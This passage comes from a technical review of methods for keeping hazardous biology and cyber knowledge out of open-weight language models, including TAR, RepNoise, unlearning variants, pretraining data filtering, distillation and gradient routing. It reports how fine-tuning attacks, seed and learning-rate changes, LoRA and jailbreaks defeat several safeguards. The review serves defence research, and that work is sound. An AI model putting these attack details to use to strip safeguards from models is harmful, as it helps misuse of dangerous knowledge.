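A natural choice for the tamper-resistance loss is the negative of the attacker's loss. The attacker fine-tunes the model to lower its cross-entropy on hazardous text, so the defender could train the model so that this cross-entropy is high after the attack. An earlier defence used this approach.

When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to maximise an attacker's cross-entropy loss, the loss rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack but stayed low at later ones, so the attacker only had to keep training. Cross-entropy also has no upper limit, so maximising it can make training unstable.

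An average can hide this failure. Suppose the program checks 16 points along an attack and finds a loss of 100 at the first two and 2 at the other 14. The average of 14.25 looks excellent for the defender, even though the attacker ends with a loss of 2. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because Tamirisa and colleagues limited the size of the loss in their comparison and still saw the same pattern.

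They got better results by maximising entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Here p is the probability of one token, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Entropy is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is ln 128,256, or about 11.76. The average can approach that figure only if entropy is high at nearly every point in the attack. During training with this loss, entropy eventually rose throughout the simulated attacks.

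The effect also lasted beyond 64 steps. In one biology attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's cross-entropy never fell below 7 and stopped improving after about 200 steps. At a cross-entropy of 7, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. The same attack on a model unlearned with LLMU needed fewer than 20 steps to reach the range where WMDP accuracy recovers.

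Longer simulated attacks made the resistance last longer, so a developer can get more resistance by using more computing power. Tamirisa and colleagues chose 64-step attacks as a compromise. Even so, they needed eight high-end graphics processors for a model with 8 billion weights, and they list the computing power needed to scale to larger models as a limitation.

### Results against 26 attacks

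Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B with 26 fine-tuning attacks in biology and 24 each in chemistry and cybersecurity. The attacks varied in their training texts, step sizes and other settings, and by default ran for 500 steps. The table shows WMDP accuracy before the attacks and the average after them. General knowledge is MMLU accuracy before the attacks, excluding the subjects closest to the hazardous material.

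| Subject | Defence | General knowledge | WMDP before attacks | WMDP after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | None | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology | LLMU | 65.5% | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| Biology | RMU | 65.8% | 31.2% | 64.9% |
| Biology | TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry | None | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry | RMU | 67.6% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
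| Cybersecurity | None | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity | RMU | 66.8% | 29.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybersecurity | TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

After correction for guessing, the attacks raised the share of biology questions that the RMU model could answer from 8% to 53%, close to the undefended model's 61%. For the TAR model, the share rose only from 4% to 14%.

Both phases contribute to this result. With Random Mapping alone, biology accuracy was 27.3% before the attacks and 61.6% afterwards. With the main phase alone, it was 47.3% before and 35.5% afterwards, so attacks meant to restore the model's knowledge of biology lowered its score on average. This suggests that TAR works at least partly by disrupting fine-tuning.

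### What TAR costs

TAR lowered the raw general-knowledge score by 12.6 points in the biology experiment and by 10.6 points on average over the three subjects. RMU lowered it by only 1.5 points. In biology, TAR cut the corrected share of general questions the model could answer from 56% to 40%.

Developers can choose a milder version by reducing λ, the weight on the tamper-resistance loss. With λ at 1 instead of 4, the biology model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and averaged 39.9% on WMDP after the attacks. The stronger version scored 7.8 points lower on general knowledge and 4.7 points lower on WMDP after the attacks.

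People can still fine-tune a TAR model for some ordinary purposes. Training the biology version on economics texts raised its economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP biology score rose by only two points. But when an attack fails to restore hazardous knowledge, the model's general ability also tends to be low afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues think this is acceptable because the attacker ends up with the damaged model. They acknowledge that innocent users would have to keep hazardous text out of their training data, which could be difficult for a virology laboratory.

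TAR was much less effective at protecting refusals. Here, the tamper-resistance loss rewards the attacked model for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. Before the attacks, though, jailbreaks succeeded more often against TAR (31.4%) than against ordinary training (14.7%). The model's conversation score on MT-Bench also fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

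Tamirisa and colleagues also report weak spots in the knowledge safeguard. Its resistance varied against LoRA and similar methods, and against some step sizes the simulated attacks hadn't covered. They tested only fine-tuning, not other ways of changing a model.

One earlier version failed against attacks that used harmless and hazardous text in sequence. Adding a simulated attack of this type lowered accuracy after such attacks from 58.7% to 29.7%, and average accuracy over all 26 attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers can therefore repair a weakness they know about, but attackers can look for new ones after the release, when the developer can no longer change the downloaded copies.

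### What happened when others ran the attacks

Qi and colleagues, from Princeton University and Google, tested TAR and a second defence, RepNoise (Representation Noising). Domenic Rosati and colleagues introduced RepNoise in 2024 to stop people from fine-tuning a chat model to answer harmful requests. Like Random Mapping, it pushes activations on harmful material towards random noise at every layer. Rosati's team reported that the protected model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but acknowledged that training with large steps could defeat the defence.

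Qi and colleagues mostly tested each defence against the kinds of attack it was said to withstand, with small changes to how they ran them.

Qi and colleagues first varied the random seed, the number that determines choices such as the order of the training texts. RepNoise's original test code never shuffled the texts, so every run gave the same result. They turned shuffling on and ran each attack five times. At two of the three step sizes, the most harmful of the five models scored almost the same as an unprotected Llama 2 model after the same attack.

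They repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks on the updated biology model. The developers had reported that two failed completely and the third raised WMDP accuracy to only about 45%. Over five seeds, the best run of each attack reached more than 60%, close to the original model's score.

The best run matters because an attacker can try several times and keep the most successful model. If a single run works with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is

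1 − (1 − p)⁵

An attack that works only 30% of the time therefore succeeds at least once in five attempts 83% of the time.

Tamirisa and colleagues later found a cause for part of this problem. A standard data-loading tool had been replacing their chosen seeds with a default, so the test attacks presented texts in orders that the model had already been trained against in TAR's simulated attacks. After they fixed this, resistance was consistent across seeds for 500 steps but varied at 1,000.

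Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' custom training code with a widely used standard trainer. This made attacks on TAR more reliable and left the model protected with RepNoise as vulnerable as the unprotected one. An attacker would probably use the standard trainer anyway.

Under two of the original schedules for changing the step size during training, Qi and colleagues saw extremely large gradients in the first few steps and a sudden jump in the attacker's loss. They suspect that these gradients broke the model by causing large, unintended changes to its weights. When they chose a schedule that kept the early steps stable, the loss fell smoothly to zero and the attack consistently recovered most of the WMDP score. This fits the ablation in which fine-tuning lowered the model's score. TAR had made the model hard to train in some ways, but its resistance could depend on the attacker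 not correcting the instability.

The prompt format mattered too, but only for the first TAR model, whose score had jumped when they used Llama 3's conversation format.

Neither TAR nor RepNoise seems to have removed the knowledge or ability it targeted. Unrelated text from TAR's retain set brought back most of the TAR model's biology score, and RepNoise lost much of its effect after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

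### Averages and side effects

Qi and colleagues also object to reporting an average over all attacks. Of the 28 biology attacks in TAR's original evaluation, 20 were variations of the same fine-tuning method on the same dataset, and only two used LoRA, which largely broke the safeguard. Suppose that 26 attacks left a model at 25% and the other two restored it to 70%. The average would be

(26 × 25% + 2 × 70%) / 28 ≈ 28%

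Anyone who tried either of the two successful attacks would recover the knowledge, even though the average looks like almost complete protection. That average applies to an attacker who picks a method at random, but a real attacker can try several or read which one worked for someone else.

TAR also damaged the model more than the MMLU results indicated. On MMLU, a model only has to favour the right letter, but many other tests require it to write an answer. Qi and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after applying the updated biology version of TAR.

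| Test | Before TAR | After TAR |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7% | 55.0% |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 74.4% | 4.8% |
| Varied reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1% | 24.9% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests answered (HEx-PHI) | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2% | 32.2% |

The model often wrote nonsense on these tests, even though school mathematics is unrelated to biological weapons. It also answered more harmful requests in other areas than before. Qi and colleagues suggest that the new training may have undone some of its earlier refusal training.

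### From 5,000 steps to hundreds

The first version of the TAR paper, as quoted by Qi and colleagues, claimed resistance to fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported tests against 28 attackers. The revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps, about a tenth as many, and reports 26 attacks, each averaged over three seeds.

The revised claim is much easier to defend, but whether it holds still depends on how the attacker trains the model. Qi and colleagues recovered the knowledge within 1,000 steps by using a more stable schedule, and LoRA fine-tuning was already a known weakness.

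They accept that such methods may still make misuse harder in some cases, and that later versions may do better. They also see value in more modest protections, such as keeping ordinary users from undoing a safeguard by accident. But the added difficulty protects an open-weight model less than it would if every attacker had to break the safeguard separately. Once one attacker has broken it, others can use the modified model.

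### Standard tests for tampering

Defences were hard to test independently, partly because each came with its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) introduced a common set of tests. It cites a review which found that papers on defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in tests by other researchers is only several hundred.

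They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, including Llama 3 8B with TAR and with four other defences. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They counted only models that had lost no more than 10% of their original score on a general-knowledge test, because a model that complies with every request but has lost its abilities is little help to an attacker.

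A grader scored the replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how willing, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after their most damaging attacks. Picking the highest score from many attempts may exaggerate the result slightly, since some high scores are partly luck, but a real attacker would also pick the most damaging attack.

These results are about refusal. A model can give a confident, specific answer that is wrong, so a high score doesn't show that it has recovered knowledge about weapons. The results are therefore strong evidence that TAR and the other defences don't preserve refusals, but weaker evidence about whether TAR prevents a model from recovering hazardous knowledge.

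Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, used WMDP biology questions and measured models every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they calculated

score = (1 − WMDP accuracy) × general accuracy

and combined the results over the whole attack. General accuracy is the average on three tests, including MMLU. Multiplying the two parts means that a model can't get a good score by being safe but useless.

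TAR came last of the 11 models, scoring 0.145, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. TAR's average safety was 0.917, which corresponds to a WMDP accuracy of about 8%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the model must often have failed to give a usable answer. Its average general accuracy of only 0.144 suggests the same problem.

Whether this collapse counts as a failure of TAR depends partly on when it happens. The mathematics and programming results show that the TAR model was already badly damaged before any attack. If the model had worked well until someone trained it on hazardous text, and only then broken, the defence would have worked as intended and the combined score would have penalised it unfairly.

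The rest of the ranking is hard to interpret. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence against tampering, came first with 0.358. A model can score well on this measure if it has good general abilities and knew little dangerous biology from the start. The best defended Llama model scored 0.321, slightly higher than the undefended one, but Dahlgren and Muhamed used only 100 questions per test, so the difference could easily be chance.

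Two other 2026 papers, *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav), found that some safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning fail even without it. Of the two defences that Kuo and colleagues tested, TAR held up better.

### Unlearning that resists relearning

Researchers have also tried to strengthen unlearning methods like RMU against later fine-tuning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) trains the model to keep failing on the forget set when its weights change slightly in any direction. AntiDote trains it against changes produced by a second network. Invariance-based unlearning (ILU) adds a penalty meant to keep the unlearning stable across different kinds of later training.

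With any of these methods, a model may resist relearning only because it has become bad at learning anything. TAR's retain loss wouldn't detect this, because it measures the model's abilities before the simulated attack, not whether the model can still learn.

Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Change Is Damage*, proposed a remedy called update-matched unlearning (UMU), which a developer can apply to a model that has already been through RMU. Training starts with two copies of the unlearned model. One stays frozen as a reference, and the other becomes the defended model. In each round, the program does the following:

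1. It fine-tunes a temporary copy of the defended model on the forgotten material for 20 steps and records how the weights change.
2. It applies the recorded change to both the defended model and the reference.
3. It adjusts the defended model so that, after the change, it still fails on the forget set but matches the reference on the retain set.

The second step is the new idea. Suppose the recorded change raises the reference model's probability of answering a harmless question correctly from 40% to 60%. UMU compares the defended model with the updated reference, which pushes its probability towards 60%. Comparing it with the old reference would push the probability back towards 40%, and so train the model to resist useful learning. Before choosing a final version, the developer also briefly trains several candidates on a new task to see how well they learn.

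The table shows the results of adding UMU to RMU, from Li, Tao and colleagues. TOFU contains facts about invented authors, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning. FaithUn contains facts about real people that the models had learned in pretraining. The first two results show how much forgotten material came back after the most successful attack they tried, so lower is better. In these attacks, they either retrained each model on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested it on the rest, or fine-tuned it on harmless instructions. The last column shows accuracy on a news-classification task after they trained the model for it.

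| Facts and model | Relearning from a tenth of the facts | Relearning from harmless instructions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama 3.2 3B | 88.0% → 52.3% | 20.3% → 15.4% | 79.7% → 84.0% |
| TOFU, Qwen3 4B | 89.1% → 53.0% | 20.9% → 15.9% | 82.0% → 85.6% |
| FaithUn, Llama 3.2 3B | 52.6% → 15.8% | 14.3% → 5.3% | 78.1% → 83.2% |
| FaithUn, Qwen3 4B | 41.8% → 12.3% | 23.6% → 10.5% | 81.6% → 85.2% |

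The models with UMU relearned less of the forgotten material and were better at learning the new task. A separate comparison, using gradient difference instead of RMU, supports the explanation. With the old reference, Llama recovered 23.9% of the TOFU material and reached 78.9% on the news task. With the updated reference, it reached 85.2% on the news task and lost little resistance, recovering 25.0% of the TOFU material.

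Even with UMU, both TOFU models produced more than half of the forgotten material after the stronger attack. On FaithUn, every unlearned model scored 0% before the attacks, with or without UMU. The questions are multiple choice, so a model that had lost the facts should sometimes have guessed correctly. By Deeb and Roger's definition, these models had therefore not lost the facts, and had probably learned to avoid the right answers.

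For WMDP, Li, Tao and colleagues tested only RMU on Llama 3.2 3B. UMU again reduced recovery of the unlearned knowledge and improved learning of the news task, but it slightly reduced retained knowledge and general ability. The method needs little compute, about half an hour on one GPU for a model of this size on TOFU, but a developer has to repeat the rehearsal for each unlearned model.

UMU's developers tried several step sizes and training lengths in their attacks and reported the worst result, which is a more demanding test than a single fixed attack. On one model, they also tested attacks that changed all the weights. UMU still reduced recovery, even though its training had simulated only LoRA-style changes. But the developers ran these attacks themselves, on models with 3 or 4 billion weights. TAR also looked strong in its developers' tests, until attacks with a different seed and a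 more stable schedule showed how much an attacker could recover.

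## Keeping the knowledge out of the weights from the start

RMU and TAR both start from a model that already has hazardous knowledge. A developer could instead remove the hazardous texts from the data before training. Li and colleagues objected in 2024 that attackers could put the knowledge back by fine-tuning, and that most users have no say in how a model's developer prepares the data.

Fine-tuning undoes RMU too, so the objection favours RMU only when the model is closed and the provider can run RMU again. For open-weight models, the comparison depends on how much fine-tuning an attacker needs. Fine-tuning on ten harmless biology papers undoes most of RMU's effect, whereas teaching a model something it never knew takes far more fine-tuning.

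### Training without the hazardous texts

O'Brien and colleagues, mostly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this in 2025 by training language models from scratch. They trained each 6.9-billion-weight model on 550 billion tokens, either unfiltered or with texts related to biological threats removed.

The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers in the WMDP biology forget set. About 92% of the pretraining documents pass this check because they contain fewer than two of the terms. A small classifier then checks the rest and discards those it rates as hazardous. Word-matching takes so little computation that building and running the whole filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

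The stricter version skips the classifier and discards every document with two or more listed terms, or 8.4% of the pretraining set. The list includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", so much of the discarded text was probably harmless. When the filter removed a document only if the classifier rated it more likely hazardous than not, it removed just 0.9%. The looser version in the table uses the classifier only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, which contain extra scientific text.

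| Training text | WMDP biology, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Stricter filter | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Looser filter | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the hazardous biology scores to about chance and barely changed the general scores, but the general scores are a poor measure of ordinary virology knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested school and college biology separately but left out MMLU's virology questions, which overlap heavily with WMDP. A filter that discards documents about coronaviruses probably leaves the model knowing much less harmless virology, as RMU does.

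The researchers fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens, to see whether an attacker could put the knowledge back. They report that the filtered models resisted this attack and withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with other safeguards.

The other safeguards were two forms of circuit breaking, the method closest to RMU. One trains the model to turn its activations on hazardous text away from their original direction. The other also trains the model against artificial disturbances to its activations, which makes this form similar to TAR. O'Brien and colleagues didn't run TAR because it takes a lot of compute, is delicate, and had done badly in other researchers' tests.

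Comparing step counts overstates the filtered models' lead over TAR, whose developers claim resistance to hundreds of steps. TAR's developers used more text in each step. Their 500-step attacks processed up to 64,000 passages, while the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models processed 160,000, or 2.5 times as many.

The contrast was clearer with fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology unchanged. This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge and weren't just failing to use it.

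O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a high barrier, since anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble finding good training text, which they think could cost tens of thousands of dollars. They base this on what WMDP cost to make, but that money paid for expert-written questions, while the papers in the forget set were already public. The argument is stronger for texts with real weapons instructions, which would be much harder to collect.

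### Hazardous text in the prompt

The filtered models could still use hazardous text in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model had written from abstracts in the forget set. They showed the filtered models the relevant abstract with each question.

Circuit breaking prevented this because it disrupts how the model processes hazardous text, even when the user supplies it. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model also helped against prompts that contained solved examples. But no combination withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract.

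The weakness could be useful for a closed model. A provider could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive papers for vetted virologists and withhold the database from everyone else, serving both groups with one set of weights.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the real knowledge harder to learn. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions.

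### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering requires a developer to sort the entire training set. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) proposed a method that uses distillation and needs only a small labelled sample. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the probabilities that another model, the teacher, gives to each possible next token. Developers already use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their models.

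A teacher model that has been through unlearning may still have hazardous knowledge in its weights, but little of it shows in the model's outputs. A student model that starts from random weights and learns only from those outputs picks up the teacher's useful abilities but little of the hazardous knowledge.

An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much the starting weights matter. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs, one starting as the bilingual model and the other from random weights. Both matched it almost perfectly, so nobody could have told from their outputs which would learn Korean faster. But when the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual student relearned it much faster than the other, which took about as long as the English-only model.

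The method also worked with teachers trained with RMU or other unlearning methods, although a student copies its teacher's faults. In a test of forgetting multiplication and division, a teacher trained with RMU had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction. A teacher trained with a method that makes the model's predictions as uncertain as possible had 80% accuracy, and its student was more robust.

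Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

Suppose a weight is 0.5, the random number is 0.2, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1. The damaged weight is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212, so most of the damage comes from shrinking the weight. If α is 0, nothing changes. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from random weights.

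A higher α makes the lost ability harder to relearn, but the repair takes longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data. These results come from removing Korean or arithmetic from models with 100 million and 300 million weights.

The WMDP results are less impressive. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with α at 0.25. It made unlearning harder to reverse in both biology and cybersecurity, but lowered MMLU accuracy by about five points. Existing methods, such as sharpness-aware minimisation, offered a similar balance of robustness and general ability. With higher values of α, MMLU accuracy fell from the original model's 55% to 37% at 0.35 and to 25%, or chance, at 0.6.

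They think the model got too little repair training. They used 300 million tokens for it, 0.015% of the 2 trillion Google trained the model on. In the small models, an α of 0.6 required 20% to 35% of the original training data. For Gemma, that share would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. A large developer could afford to run that test. Until someone does, it is unclear whether UNDO's strong settings work on WMDP.

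### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Normally, any training text can change any of a model's weights. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of the same name that lets chosen texts change only a particular part of the model. After training, the developer deletes that part.

Gradient routing's main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates missing labels. Once part of the model specialises in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject also tend to use and change that part. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about trees and forests. When they left some of these stories unlabelled, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering did. When every story was labelled, filtering was the most robust method.

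They also tried the method on virology in a model with 700 million weights, routing the updates for 20 words such as "virus" and "vaccine" to a chosen part of the model. Deleting that part hurt prediction of general web text even more than prediction of the WMDP biology papers, so they repaired the model with brief training. After they retrained it on two of the papers, its cross-entropy on other papers was 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on web text. This difference is real but small. On average, the model gave the correct next token about 83% of the original probability in the biology papers (e^−0.182) and 97% in web text.

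Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved on this with selective gradient masking. They trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved a small share of each layer for biology. Training followed three rules:

- Articles labelled as biology change only the reserved weights.
- For articles labelled as other subjects, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
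- Unlabelled articles train the whole model as usual.

After deleting the reserved weights, they fine-tuned the model on biology articles and counted how many steps it needed to match an ordinary model at predicting such text.

| Method | Steps to regain biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |

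Masking needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance, but it still worked well when some of the data was mislabelled. In a separate test on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models had less leakage, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights. None of their models was large enough to give meaningful WMDP scores.

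Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), gives a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. A provider can switch each module on or off for different customers. GRAM needs one training run, whereas filtering would need five to produce the same five versions of the model.

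In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep, and filtering scored 0.96. A score of 0.95 means that the model predicts that kind of text as well as an ordinary model does after 95% of its training. On one removed topic, GRAM scored 0.61 and filtering scored 0.65. Even the model trained on filtered data did fairly well on that topic, presumably because stories on different topics share most of their language.

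GRAM performed close to filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning did. But the fine-tuning used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as the *Deep Ignorance* attack. Roland and colleagues expect much more fine-tuning to partly restore the knowledge, even in a filtered model.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

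Gradient masking and GRAM both have to be in place during pretraining. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, adapted the idea to finished mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Their method, REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), works as follows:

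1. It finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, adds copies of them, and weakens the originals.
2. It trains the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the copies and general text only the original experts, while the router learns to send hazardous tokens to the copies.
3. It deletes the copies and applies a light round of RMU to the rest of the model.

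On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the copies lowered WMDP biology accuracy by 48.4 points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than three points. Jin and colleagues then compared REX with other unlearning methods after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. The RMU model's score rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%, while the REX model's rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. After correcting for guessing, the share of questions the model could answer rose from 25% to 71% with RMU and from 10% to 24% with REX.

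REX had an advantage in this comparison. Jin and colleagues restored the removable experts before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb hazardous knowledge during it. A developer can do this before releasing a model, but someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts and would fine-tune the remaining weights directly. The result is therefore good evidence that a developer can keep training a model without bringing the knowledge back, but weak evidence that REX would stop an attacker.

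### What developers disclose about filtering

According to O'Brien and colleagues, by August 2025 Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content from their pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that it worked. In March 2026, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues found in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that model cards still often omit how much data was filtered and how much compute this used.

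OpenAI researchers found that filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss, the company's 2025 open-weight models. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the filter missed too much or the models learned the material some other way.

Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works may depend heavily on how a developer does it. It seems to work best on whole scientific fields, but has done less well on narrow scientific topics and on tendencies, such as writing toxic text, that don't depend on precise facts. It is still unclear whether filtering can work for cybersecurity, where attack and defence overlap.

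Two of WMDP's authors, Steven Basart and Dan Hendrycks, also contributed to this review, which treats the choice of training data as a key safeguard for open-weight models.

### Which methods suit a finished model

| Method | Added computing cost | Resistance to relearning | Useful knowledge lost | Works on a finished model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Minutes for a small model | Ten harmless papers undo most of it | 1–2 MMLU points, but much of virology | Yes |
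| Filtering | Under 1% of a training run | Up to 10,000 steps on hazardous text | Little in general; virology not measured | No |
| UNDO | 60–80% of retraining at full strength | Equal to filtering in small models; no clear lead on WMDP | About 5 MMLU points at a mild setting | Yes, but expensive |
| Selective gradient masking | 5–6% of a training run | Seven times as many steps as RMU | Slightly worse general prediction | No |
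| REX | Further training of the model | Strong during the developer's own fine-tuning | Under 3 MMLU points | Yes, if it has experts |

For a new open-weight model, filtering has the best evidence. It takes little compute, and researchers tested the *Deep Ignorance* models against the most demanding fine-tuning attack. Gradient routing makes more sense when labels are unreliable or the developer wants several versions of a model, but its tests have been less severe.

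Filtering adds little compute only when the developer is going to train a model anyway. Each *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,600 processor-hours to train, and leading models take far more. RMU needs much less compute and doesn't require the original training data, so it is practical for someone who has only the finished weights. It is also quicker to apply if experts identify a new danger after training, when it is too late to filter the data.

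REX also works on finished models, which narrows this advantage. But it needs more training than RMU, and it doesn't work on models without experts, such as Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.
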